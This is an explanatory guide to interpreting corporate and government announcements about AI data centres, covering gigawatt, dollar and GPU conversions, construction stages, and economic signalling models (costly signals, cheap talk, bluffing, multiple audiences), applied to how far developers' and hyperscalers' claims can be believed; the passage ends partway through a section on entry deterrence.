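# How to Read Announcements of AI Spending, Data Centers and Capabilities

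## What gets announced, and why the figures cannot be taken at face value

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of specialized computers that train and run AI systems. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. Companies and governments usually announce them years before they start operating. They also announce how much they will spend, how many chips they have ordered and what their next model can do, and hardly anyone outside these organizations can check any of it at the time.

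Most of the figures in such statements are accurate in some sense, so sorting the statements into true and false is of limited use. It is more useful to ask what a reader should believe, given that someone made the statement. The first step is to learn who issues these figures and what they measure.

### The announcements and who makes them

Spending totals come mostly from hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and run cloud data centers worldwide. As listed companies, they publish guidance, an estimate of their own future spending or revenue. The figure that matters for data centers is capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capex guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion as of October 2026. *AI spending surge puts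 tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

Hyperscalers, AI developers such as OpenAI, and property developers all favor power capacity, in gigawatts, when they promote a site. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of building "tens of gigawatts this decade". Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips, use the unit too. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose fiscal years run ahead of the calendar, said it expected its neocloud partners to go from about 3 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025 to 8 a year later. Neoclouds usually pay for their chips with debt secured on customer contracts, so they generally need a committed customer before a bank will lend. Hyperscalers can pay for much of a building with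 money from their other businesses, though in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in.

Sellers announce chip orders as often as buyers do. On the same call, NVIDIA said that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would deploy another 2 million GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI computation) over about two years. Nine months earlier, on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), NVIDIA said an agreement with Saudi Arabia covered 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs over three years. The Saudi order resembles a national investment pledge, in which a government names a sum or quantity that companies, often foreign ones, will put into the country over several years.

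Companies also make capability claims, AI developers about what their models can do and chipmakers about their hardware. NVIDIA, for example, told investors that its new Vera Rubin systems process 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation.

Some announcements mix several of these. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025) reports that in November 2025 NVIDIA agreed to invest "up to" $10 billion in the AI developer Anthropic and Microsoft "up to" $5 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The two investment figures are maximums. Adding all three sums to get $45 billion may also count some money twice, since Anthropic can pay for computing with its investors' money.

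### Gigawatts, dollars and chips

A site's capacity in gigawatts is the maximum rate at which it can draw electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which would serve around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company documents, estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

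The first trap is that a site has more than one capacity. Facility power covers everything inside the fence, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power covers only the computers and the equipment that links them. For a site full of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, Epoch AI works outward from the chips. Multiply the power of the GPUs by 1.53 to get the power of whole servers, by 1.14 to add the rest of the IT equipment, and by 1.4 to get the peak power of the facility:

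1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

In a site with 1 gigawatt of facility power, the IT equipment gets about 710 megawatts, of which the GPUs get about 410. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI covered in late 2026 had 15.7 gigawatts of capacity by IT power and 20.4 by facility power. Either number would be correct in a press release, and companies often don't specify which one they are using.

A gigawatt of data center capacity costs somewhere between $30 billion and $60 billion, depending on the definition, the date and the generation of chips. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The same model typically gives $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage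 Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, while NVIDIA's own figure was $50–60 billion. Bernstein's analyst thought NVIDIA was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. The server manufacturer Foxconn expects data centers with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

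Even a single company's figures can change from one announcement to the next. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, put the cost at $60 billion in August 2026 and at perhaps $50 billion in a speech two months later. NVIDIA's estimates of its revenue per gigawatt also changed. In November 2025 Huang gave $20–25 billion for the Hopper generation of chips and about $30 billion for its successor, Blackwell. By August 2026 NVIDIA was giving $18 billion and $25 billion for the same two generations, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Neither set of estimates is necessarily wrong, but the second makes revenue per gigawatt appear to rise much more steeply across generations.

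Estimates of chips per gigawatt vary just as much. NVIDIA estimates that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. Wccftech gives Foxconn's figure as 3,557 racks per gigawatt, or about 256,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. Dividing Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt by its $5.9 million per Blackwell rack gives about 5,900 racks, or about 427,000 GPUs. Much of the gap between the last two comes from the power assumed for each rack, since Foxconn's figures imply about 280 kilowatts and Bernstein's about 170.

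Announced chip counts can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs, 100,000 if the writer is counting superchips, or 3.6 million if the writer is counting racks. In Epoch AI's experience, people usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

Suppose a company announces $100 billion for data centers and gives no other figure. At $60 billion per gigawatt and Foxconn's density, the money buys 1.7 gigawatts and about 430,000 GPUs. At $30 billion per gigawatt and Bernstein's density, it buys 3.3 gigawatts and 1.4 million GPUs. Each of these conversion rates has a respectable source, yet the GPU counts differ by more than a factor of three. The counts are also not comparable, because the rates describe different chips.

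To compare sites that use different chips, analysts convert each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's older H100 chips that would match its peak performance. Power alone is a poor measure of that capacity. By Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas has 824 megawatts and the equivalent of 1,019,000, so it has more computing capacity on paper despite having less power. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips.

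Dollar totals also differ in what they count. In August 2026, NVIDIA's finance chief put capex for the year at nearly $800 billion for the top five hyperscalers, while the $720–740 billion above covers four. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, in Amazon's quarterly spending, but Amazon's annual guidance is for cash capex. Meta will own only 20% of two projects expected to cost $41 billion and will rent the buildings, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's stake will count as capex at all. A falling total can also mislead. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't show whether Microsoft wants less capacity.

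### From bare land to running chips

A developer first secures land, by buying it or by paying for an option to buy. It then applies for permits, which in the United States typically cover construction, water and air quality. Air quality is included because the backup diesel generators pollute. The developer also needs a power agreement, so it asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting to connect. Some builders avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity. Abilene, for example, was to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

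Financing and equipment orders come next, or happen at the same time. Buyers need to order transformers, turbines, cooling machinery and chips well ahead. Huang told investors in August 2026 that buyers can no longer simply purchase the technology and set it up, and that they have to secure "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the empty building), often two or three years ahead. Construction begins when crews clear the ground. At the large US sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, going from clearing the ground to a full gigawatt took, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years.

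After the roof goes on, the utility or the on-site plant still has to energize the building (connect and switch on its power), and technicians have to install the chips and get them working together. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer where cooling or power equipment is missing. Delivered chips can sit idle for much of that time. In Berlin in October 2026, Huang said that a site that would earn $40 billion a year loses $10 billion in revenue if it opens three months late. He was promoting a prefabricated system that NVIDIA says can cut on-site installation from six months to as little as 14 days, according to *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报.

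Large campuses go through these stages one building at a time, and companies do not always make the phases clear. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has a design capacity of 5 gigawatts, but Quartz gives 2030 as the completion date for a 2-gigawatt first phase. Developers can also cancel later phases. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Sites also run late, and satellite images and filings make it possible to measure how often. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, while others wait until its computers are online.

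### One site, four true descriptions

A hypothetical project shows how this affects the terms used. A developer plans a campus with 1 gigawatt of facility power, including cooling and losses, on land that has an empty factory. The factory accounts for 100 megawatts, and three new buildings account for 300 megawatts each.

| Month | What has happened | What the developer can truthfully call the site | Power switched on |
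|---|---|---|---|
| January | It holds an option on the land and a letter of intent from a customer | "Announced" | 0 |
| April | It has bought the land, asked the utility for 1 gigawatt, and applied for permits for the factory and two new buildings | "Under development" | 0 |
| July | Crews are refitting the factory and clearing ground for the first new building | "Under construction" | 0 |
| December | Gas turbines supply 60 megawatts to the factory, where the first racks are running | "Partly live" | 60 MW |

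The letter of intent in the first row states a plan to make a deal, and either side can usually withdraw, so the project may have no firm customer in January. By December, each of the four descriptions applies to a different part of the site. Sixty megawatts are live, and another 340, covering the rest of the factory and the first new building, are under construction. The second new building is under development, and the third has only been announced, in the January press release.

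The statement "Our 1-gigawatt campus is now partly live" would be true in December, even though only about one-seventeenth of the gigawatt would be running. At NVIDIA's ratio of chips to power, the site would be running about 21,000 of an eventual 350,000 GPUs, and at Foxconn's cost estimate, the working part would represent less than $3 billion of the $47 billion total.

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Oracle announced that customers could now rent Vera Rubin systems on Oracle's cloud. The headline in 24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), presented the launch and the gigawatt scale together, but according to the article, the expansion to several gigawatts was still planned.

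The industry calls capacity "braggawatts" when developers claim it before they have lined up the permits, the grid connection or the money. Chris Sharp, chief technology officer of the data center company Digital Realty, discussed the habit with the investor Shayle Kann in an interview published by Latitude Media. Kann thought that requests for grid connections might be ten times what anyone will build, but that demand for computing was still growing explosively. If he is right, inflated requests are not evidence that the demand is imaginary.

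## Asking what the announcement cost: costly signals, cheap talk and bluffs

If requests for grid connections run to ten times what anyone will build, a utility with ten requests has to work out which one is real. All ten developers can issue the same press release. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and many of their answers start with what a statement cost the sender, their term for the party that made it.

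A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive for an insincere sender to imitate. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds nobody, and can't be checked when it is made. A bluff is an imitation of a stronger or more committed sender, meant to change what someone else does.

Spending a lot on an announcement does not make it a costly signal. A launch event with a minister on stage might cost $1 million, but a developer who doesn't intend to build can pay for one as easily as a developer who has already ordered the electrical transformers.

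### A deposit that only a serious developer would pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they cannot see how productive the applicant is. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Reaching an education level of y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y\* raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise is too small to justify the cost for the less productive workers if y\* is above 1, but it is large enough for the more productive ones if y\* is below 2. When y\* is between 1 and 2, education therefore identifies the more productive workers perfectly, even if it taught them nothing useful.

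This works only because education is harder for the weaker workers. If it were equally hard for everyone, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants a utility to take its project seriously. Suppose being believed is worth $20 million to any developer, perhaps through cheaper loans and earlier delivery of equipment. A serious developer has a 90% chance of building, while a speculator, who mostly hopes to sell the site, has a 10% chance. The utility asks for a deposit, which it returns only if the developer builds. Each developer's expected loss is the deposit multiplied by its chance of not building.

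| Deposit | Serious developer's expected loss | Speculator's expected loss | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | Both |
| $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | Only the serious developer |
| $250 million | $25 million | $225 million | Neither |

The speculator drops out when 90% of the deposit exceeds $20 million, or at deposits above about $22 million. The serious developer drops out only when 10% of it exceeds $20 million, or above $200 million. Any deposit between those two figures deters the speculator but not the serious developer.

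Within that range, the utility learns nothing more from a bigger deposit, but the serious developer's expected loss rises from $5 million on a $50 million deposit to $15 million on a $150 million one. Spence found the same waste in his job market model, where a higher y\* leaves the more productive workers worse off and the employer learns nothing more.

A non-refundable fee works less well than a deposit. If the utility charges $10 million, both developers pay, and if it charges $30 million, neither does. A flat fee can separate them only if the serious developer has more to gain, a case that Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) set out in *Undermining Mental Proof*. Suppose being believed is worth $60 million to the serious developer, who will use the cheaper loan to build a whole campus, but still $20 million to the speculator. Then only the serious developer would pay a fee between $20 million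 and $60 million.

The deposit must rise with the value of being believed. If a boom raises that value from $20 million to $200 million, the deposits that separate the two developers now range from $222 million to $2 billion, and a $50 million deposit no longer deters the speculator. Deposits also deter less when speculators can get most of the money back. If any developer who gives up can sell the site, deposit included, and recover 80% of what it paid, the speculator expects to lose only 18% of the deposit (0.9 × 0.2). Even when being believed is worth only $20 million, it would then take a deposit of about $111 million to keep the speculator out.

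### What a free statement can convey

Most announcements come with no deposit, but they can still carry some information, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They studied a sender who knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to do something slightly different from what the listener would choose. The sender can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior, the sender reveals only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

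In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang (2025) works through the simplest version, which fits the developer and the utility well. The developer knows how much of its 1,000-megawatt campus will be running in three years. To the utility, every figure from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. The utility wants to build power lines for exactly the amount that will be running, while the developer wants 50 megawatts more as a margin, so its bias is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what the utility builds and what that side wants.

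Exact figures cannot survive here. If the utility believed them, a developer expecting 300 megawatts would say 350. If the utility learned to subtract 50, the developer would say 400, and so on. Ranges can survive, provided that a developer on the border between two of them has no preference for either. With b for the bias and a₁, a₂ and so on for the borders, that condition gives

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

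Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges fit if the lowest is 0.133 wide, since 0.133 + 0.333 + 0.533 ≈ 1. The borders are therefore at 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth range does not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

So the developer can credibly tell the utility that it expects less than 133 megawatts, between 133 and 467, or more than 467. The utility responds by building for the middle of the range, which is 67, 300 or 733 megawatts. A developer that expects exactly 133 would like the utility to build 183, halfway between 67 and 300, so it gains nothing by claiming to be in the higher range. The top range is the widest because the developer's bias is upward and it would make large claims anyway.

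Jiang's formula for the remaining error implies that this coarse conversation removes about four-fifths of the utility's uncertainty, measured as variance. That is a lot for cheap talk, but it depends on the two sides wanting nearly the same thing. As the bias grows, the number of ranges falls. With two ranges, the lower one has width (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero at b = 0.25. A developer who wants 250 megawatts too many therefore cannot credibly tell the utility anything.

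A lender who must say yes or no is in a worse position than the utility, because every developer wants a yes, whatever the truth about its project. In *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) lists this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. He also notes that even where talk could be informative, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's message is unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores it.

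Comparisons can still be credible. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer that would be equally happy to lease either of its two sites is in a similar position if a customer asks which is further along.

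Bad news is also easier to believe. Jiang describes research by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken on stock analysts, some of whom may want to push up a share price. Investors can trust these analysts' negative reports but not their positive ones. Likewise, a developer that tells its lender a campus will be half the planned size deserves more belief than one that says it will be double.

### When exaggeration has a price

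Most public statements carry some cost for the speaker. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) points to penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying figures, and people's dislike of lying. He added a cost of this kind, which rises with the size of the lie, to Crawford and Sobel's model. In this version, almost every sender exaggerates and the listener knows it.

A simplified version shows why nobody stops. Leave out any limit on what the developer can claim, and suppose that exaggerating costs it k times the square of the exaggeration. In equilibrium every developer then inflates its figure by the bias divided by k. With a bias of 50 megawatts and k = 0.5, that comes to 100 megawatts, which the utility subtracts. A developer who expects 300 megawatts, and would like the utility to build for 350, has these options:

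| Claim | Utility builds for | Loss from the utility's plan | Cost of exaggerating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW (the truth) | 200 MW | 22,500 | 0 | 22,500 |
| 400 MW | 300 MW | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 450 MW | 350 MW | 0 | 11,250 | 11,250 |

The honest developer does worst, because the utility subtracts 100 megawatts from a figure that wasn't exaggerated. The developer that claims 400 megawatts ends up with the 300 it expects, so it bears the cost of lying without fooling anyone. If lying were more costly, with k = 2, the standard exaggeration would fall to 25 megawatts.

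Real claims have a ceiling because a developer can't plausibly claim more than the site could hold. In Kartik's full model, senders with modest projects can still be told apart by their inflated claims, but those with the largest projects all make the maximum claim, however much lying costs. A claim that a campus will use its full gigawatt could therefore come from a developer who expects it to use that much or from one who expects considerably less.

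All this assumes that listeners know how much to subtract. Some do not, and inflated figures mislead them. In related models that Kartik discusses, a few listeners who take claims at face value are enough to make senders exaggerate.

### Why bluffs have to be rare enough

A bluff relies on a different weakness. The listener may know how often senders bluff but not whether this one is, and finding out takes a lot of effort.

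A simple betting game shows how far a bluffer can go. Two players have put $5 each into a pot. The first player draws a card, which is strong half the time, and can then bet another $10. The second player can fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and seeing the card. Calling a bluff wins $20, the pot plus the bet. Calling a strong card loses $10. If a share q of all bets are bluffs, the second player's average gain from calling is

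20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10

This is positive only if q is more than one-third.

Suppose the first player bets on every strong card and bluffs on a quarter of the weak ones. One bet in five is a bluff, so the second player should always fold, and every bluff wins $10. If the first player instead bluffs on every weak card, half of all bets are bluffs, so the second player should always call, and every bluff loses $10. Neither player can gain by changing strategy when the first player bluffs on half of the weak cards, which makes a third of the bets bluffs, and the second player calls half the time. Bluffs then break even on average.

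How rare bluffs must be to work depends on the stakes. If a challenger loses L when a claim is genuine and gains G when it is a bluff, bluffs work as long as they make up less than L/(L + G) of all claims. Suppose a developer announces a gigawatt campus to scare a rival away from the same region. The rival would lose $100 million by building next to a real campus and make $50 million by building if the campus never appeared. It should stay away unless more than two-thirds of such announcements are bluffs, so the announcements can deter it even if most of them are empty.

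### Four ways to pay, and things that are hard to fake

Political scientists have gone further than economists in sorting out the ways in which a sender can pay for credibility. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two that national leaders use. A leader can tie hands, by creating a cost that falls due only if the leader backs down, or sink costs, by spending money now that will not come back. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in two respects, when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. That leaves room for two more, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. Each has an equivalent for a developer:

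| | The developer pays in any case | The cost depends on whether it builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost: a non-refundable application fee | Reducible cost: a deposit that it gets back on completion |
| **Pays later** | Installment cost: rent on the land for 20 years | Tied hands: a penalty owed to a customer if the building isn't ready |

Equipment bought in advance is a reducible cost, as a deposit is. A developer that has already bought its transformers has less left to pay, so it can finish the project for less than a competitor that has bought nothing. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

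Installment costs are the easiest to overrate, because the sender may stop paying. A 20-year lease means much less if the developer can cancel it after one year. Quek also notes that a government announcing a new military base sinks no cost until it builds the base. Similarly, a company that announces $100 billion of data centers has not yet sunk any cost on the day of the announcement.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over disputed territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the mechanisms, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. For the fourth, reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made the threat more credible. The participants were members of the public reading about imaginary countries, so the result may not apply to lenders, but it suggests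 that a modest refundable deposit can persuade people when a modest fee does not.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief. A company ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models. Building large testing facilities is a sunk cost, and regularly accounting for how data centers use their chips is an installment cost. CSET counts investment in making models easier to understand as a reducible cost. CSET also warns that companies and governments may see these costs differently, and that some signals are unintentional.

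In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either of his two mechanisms, and he was puzzled that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, explained that bluffing becomes possible again when the same act both costs money and improves the chance of winning, as mobilizing an army does. Starting construction similarly costs a developer money but puts it ahead if a rival decides to compete, so a bluffer may find some early work worth paying for.

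An older approach is to judge evidence by how easily a sender could fake it, whether or not the sender meant it as a message. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced this approach in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separates signals from indices. As Jack Snyder explains in his profile *Robert Jervis*, signals in this sense are statements of intent that anyone can easily make, while indices are evidence that is too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is to be faked. For a developer, "we will open in 2028" is a signal. The distance from the site to the nearest high-voltage line and the number of data centers the developer has already finished are indices.

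Spence borrowed Jervis's terms but defined them differently. For him, an index is something the sender cannot change, such as age, and a signal is anything the sender can change, including an expensive education. A half-finished building would therefore be an index for Jervis and a signal for Spence. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and some are easier to manipulate than others. For example, clearing a field costs far less than filling a building with servers, but both can look like progress from a distance.

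### Putting a number on it

Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that an AI company's promise to behave ethically is a signal only if companies that make the promise behave differently from those that don't. The same test applies to data centers, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it exact.

If 30 of 100 proposed campuses will be built, a reader who has heard nothing else should give each a 30% chance. Suppose the developers of all 30 announce their plans, but so do the developers of 56 (80%) of the 70 campuses that won't be built. That makes 86 announcements, so an announcement raises a campus's chance only to 30/86, or about 35%.

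Now suppose the reader looks for a deposit instead, and that 90% of builders pay one and only 10% of non-builders do. That makes 27 builders and 7 non-builders. The chance rises to 27/34, or about 79%. In general,

P(built | signal) = P(signal | built) × P(built) / P(signal)

The calculation is quicker with odds. With 30 builders and 70 non-builders, the odds of building are 3 to 7. The reader multiplies these odds by how many times more likely builders are than non-builders to send the signal, which is 100/80 = 1.25 for the announcement and 90/10 = 9 for the deposit. The size of the headline figure isn't part of the calculation, so a $100 billion announcement moves the odds no further than a $1 billion one if non-builders are just as ready to make either.

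A missing deposit is also evidence, in this case that a campus won't be built. Three builders and 63 non-builders did not pay, so a campus without a deposit has only a 3/66, or about 5%, chance of being built. This holds only if the developer had the opportunity to pay and the reader would have heard about the payment.

If everyone who pays a deposit has also put out a press release, the press release adds no evidence beyond the deposit, so the answer stays at 79%. Ten news articles based on one press release add no evidence beyond that release.

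### Where the models fail

Spence assumed that senders appear once and have no reputation to protect. That fits a speculator with a single field in Texas, but not Microsoft or NVIDIA, which face the same investors every quarter. A statement that seems to cost nothing may still damage their reputation if it proves false and investors remember it. Spence's signals also depend on listeners eventually learning who told the truth and correcting their beliefs. Large campuses take years to build, so lenders and utilities can act on wrong beliefs for a long time.

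Some serious developers cannot afford to send a costly signal. In the deposit example, a small company with a good site and a committed customer might be willing to risk $50 million but unable to raise it. A reader who saw no deposit would then wrongly conclude that the company wasn't committed.

Listeners do not always behave as the models assume, either. Quek describes an earlier experiment in which participants with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they did. According to Snyder, a central finding of Jervis's later work is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. So an investor who already believes in the boom may read a deposit, a delay and a cancellation all as good news.

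The most important failure for AI data centers is probably that senders may believe their own exaggerations. Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as deliberate. In Bertomeu's model in *Private Languages* (2026), senders incur a cost for departing from their own private estimate, not from the truth. Someone who reports that estimate faithfully can therefore pass on any error in it, and stricter rules against misreporting can just make senders report the error more faithfully.

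Deposits do not solve this problem. A speculator who has a 10% chance of building but sincerely believes it is 90% will pay up to $200 million, just as the serious developer would. The deposit then only separates confident developers from doubtful ones, and in a boom nearly all of them may be confident. If 40% of non-builders pay because they are sure they will build, 28 non-builders pay alongside the 27 builders who do. Seeing a deposit then raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a developer will build from 30% to only 49%, instead of 79%.

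## Working out whom the announcement is meant to move

A developer that overstates its plans to a utility may well understate them to nearby residents. Both can read the same press release, and so can shareholders, rivals and job applicants. Each can help the company in a different way, so a reader who knows whose decision the company needs can guess which figures are too high, which are too low and where to check.

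### Who is listening, and which way the figures lean

Companies usually make bigger claims about demand and capacity when they address investors, because investors can give them cheaper financing and a higher share price. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares companies' rank among their peers in disclosed AI investment with their rank in actual AI investment. Pressure from peers' technology led companies to overstate their investment, particularly those with more to gain from the stock market.

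Companies may also play down their spending totals. CEIBS's *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* calls it plausible that investors value technology companies highly despite doubts about their AI spending. If so, a finance chief has a reason to keep capex guidance low and talk about customers who are waiting for capacity. Lenders matter more now. In a January bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) expected companies to fund AI investment less from their own cash flow and more with debt. A lender gets nothing extra if a campus doubles in size, so it mostly wants to know who has signed a contract. A gigawatt figure with no named customer is probably meant for shareholders, and it deserves extra suspicion if the company publishes it just before a share sale but omits it from the sale documents.

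Suppliers of chips and power have to ration what they have, so buyers can gain by exaggerating their needs. Suppose a chipmaker has 100,000 GPUs, two buyers need 80,000 each, and it divides the chips in proportion to their orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 160,000 instead, it gets about 67,000. Developers similarly file oversized requests to hold a place in the interconnection queue, according to Latitude Media. Signs of exaggeration include the same project appearing in several utilities' queues and orders that shrink as soon as the shortage ends. But a company that needs a particular plot of land has a strong reason to hide its plans from the owner, so developers often buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names.

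An announcement may be meant for governments, which can offer permits, tax relief and export licenses. Governments like large totals for investment and jobs, and the easiest way to produce one is to include projects that would have happened anyway. If a company already planned to spend $60 billion and pledges $100 billion, only $40 billion is new. A reader can check for this by comparing the pledge with the company's earlier plans. The officials who negotiated the pledge probably won't point out the overlap, because they also benefit from the larger number.

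AI researchers want computing power. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new AI lab would have by far the most computing per researcher. A company can improve that ratio by hiring fewer people, and outsiders rarely learn how it divides its computing between research and customers. Companies probably tend to overstate what they offer recruits, but these claims are among the hardest to check.

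Local residents and their elected officials can block a site. Companies addressing them tend to give high job figures, often because they count temporary construction workers along with a much smaller permanent staff. Their figures for water, noise and electricity tend to be low, often because they cover only the first phase. Permit applications for backup generators and the request to the utility for power are better guides to the project's full size.

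### When a second audience keeps the sender honest

A company that tells investors one thing and residents another would be in trouble if each group heard what the company told the other. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when addressing both audiences at once makes a speaker more honest than addressing each privately, and when it makes the speaker less honest.

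In their model of cheap talk, the sender knows which of two things is true. Suppose a planned campus will be either full or half-empty. Each number in the table is what the company gains, in millions of dollars, if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the company would rather that audience believed the opposite. An honest public statement is possible only if the two numbers add up to at least zero in both cases.

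| Audiences | Campus will be full | Campus will be half-empty | Honest in private? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender and a minor rival | 30 + 10 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Only to the lender | Yes |
| Lender and a dangerous rival | 30 + 40 = 70 | 20 − 40 = −20 | Only to the lender | No |
| Shareholders and residents | 30 − 10 = 20 | −20 + 25 = 5 | To neither | Yes |

In the first two rows, the company wants its lender to know the truth, since a loan sized for a full campus would ruin the owner of a half-empty one. It wants its rival to think the campus will be full, whether or not that's true. If the rival is a minor concern, the company tells the truth publicly because of the lender, and the rival learns from the announcement too. If the rival is dangerous, the company would claim a full campus whatever the truth, so the lender can no longer believe its public statements. Farrell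 and Gibbons call the first case one-sided discipline and the second subversion.

The third row is the most surprising. In private, the company would always tell shareholders that the campus will be full and residents that it will be half-empty, so neither group can believe it. In public, both groups hear the same statement, so the company's incentives to overstate and understate how full the campus will be can cancel out.

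Farrell and Gibbons proved that if a sender would be honest with each audience in private, it can also be honest with both in public. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends the result to models like Crawford and Sobel's, in which the truth can take many values. In laboratory experiments, reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second audience changed how senders and receivers communicated.

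Sometimes a sender would rather say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a government that will build a highway through one of two neighborhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in the meantime. A company choosing between two counties for a campus has the same reason to keep both hopeful.

Backing a statement with money doesn't always make it more informative when a rival is watching. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. They found that in many cases every reasonable equilibrium is pooling, meaning that strong and weak companies choose the same contract, so investors and the competitor learn nothing from it.

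Suppose half of all companies are strong and earn 100, while the weak ones earn 70, or 40 if a rival enters their market. The rival enters only if it knows a company is weak. Average earnings would be 70 if financing revealed which companies were weak, and 85 if it didn't. In the model, the reasonable equilibria are the ones with the highest average earnings, so here the financing contracts reveal nothing. A large bond issue may therefore show that a company can borrow, but not how good its prospects are.

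This discipline depends on both audiences hearing the same claim. A phrase like "up to 1 gigawatt, starting with 100 megawatts" lets shareholders remember the larger number and residents the smaller. It helps to compare a company's investor presentation with its county filings to see whether they describe the campus the same way.

### Scaring off a rival takes more than an announcement

Spence, whose job market model appeared above, showed in a 1977 paper how an established company could keep competitors out by holding more capacity than it needed. If a competitor arrived, the company could use the spare capacity to push prices down. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked whether the company would do this once the competitor was there, and answered that it depends on what the company has already spent and can't get back.

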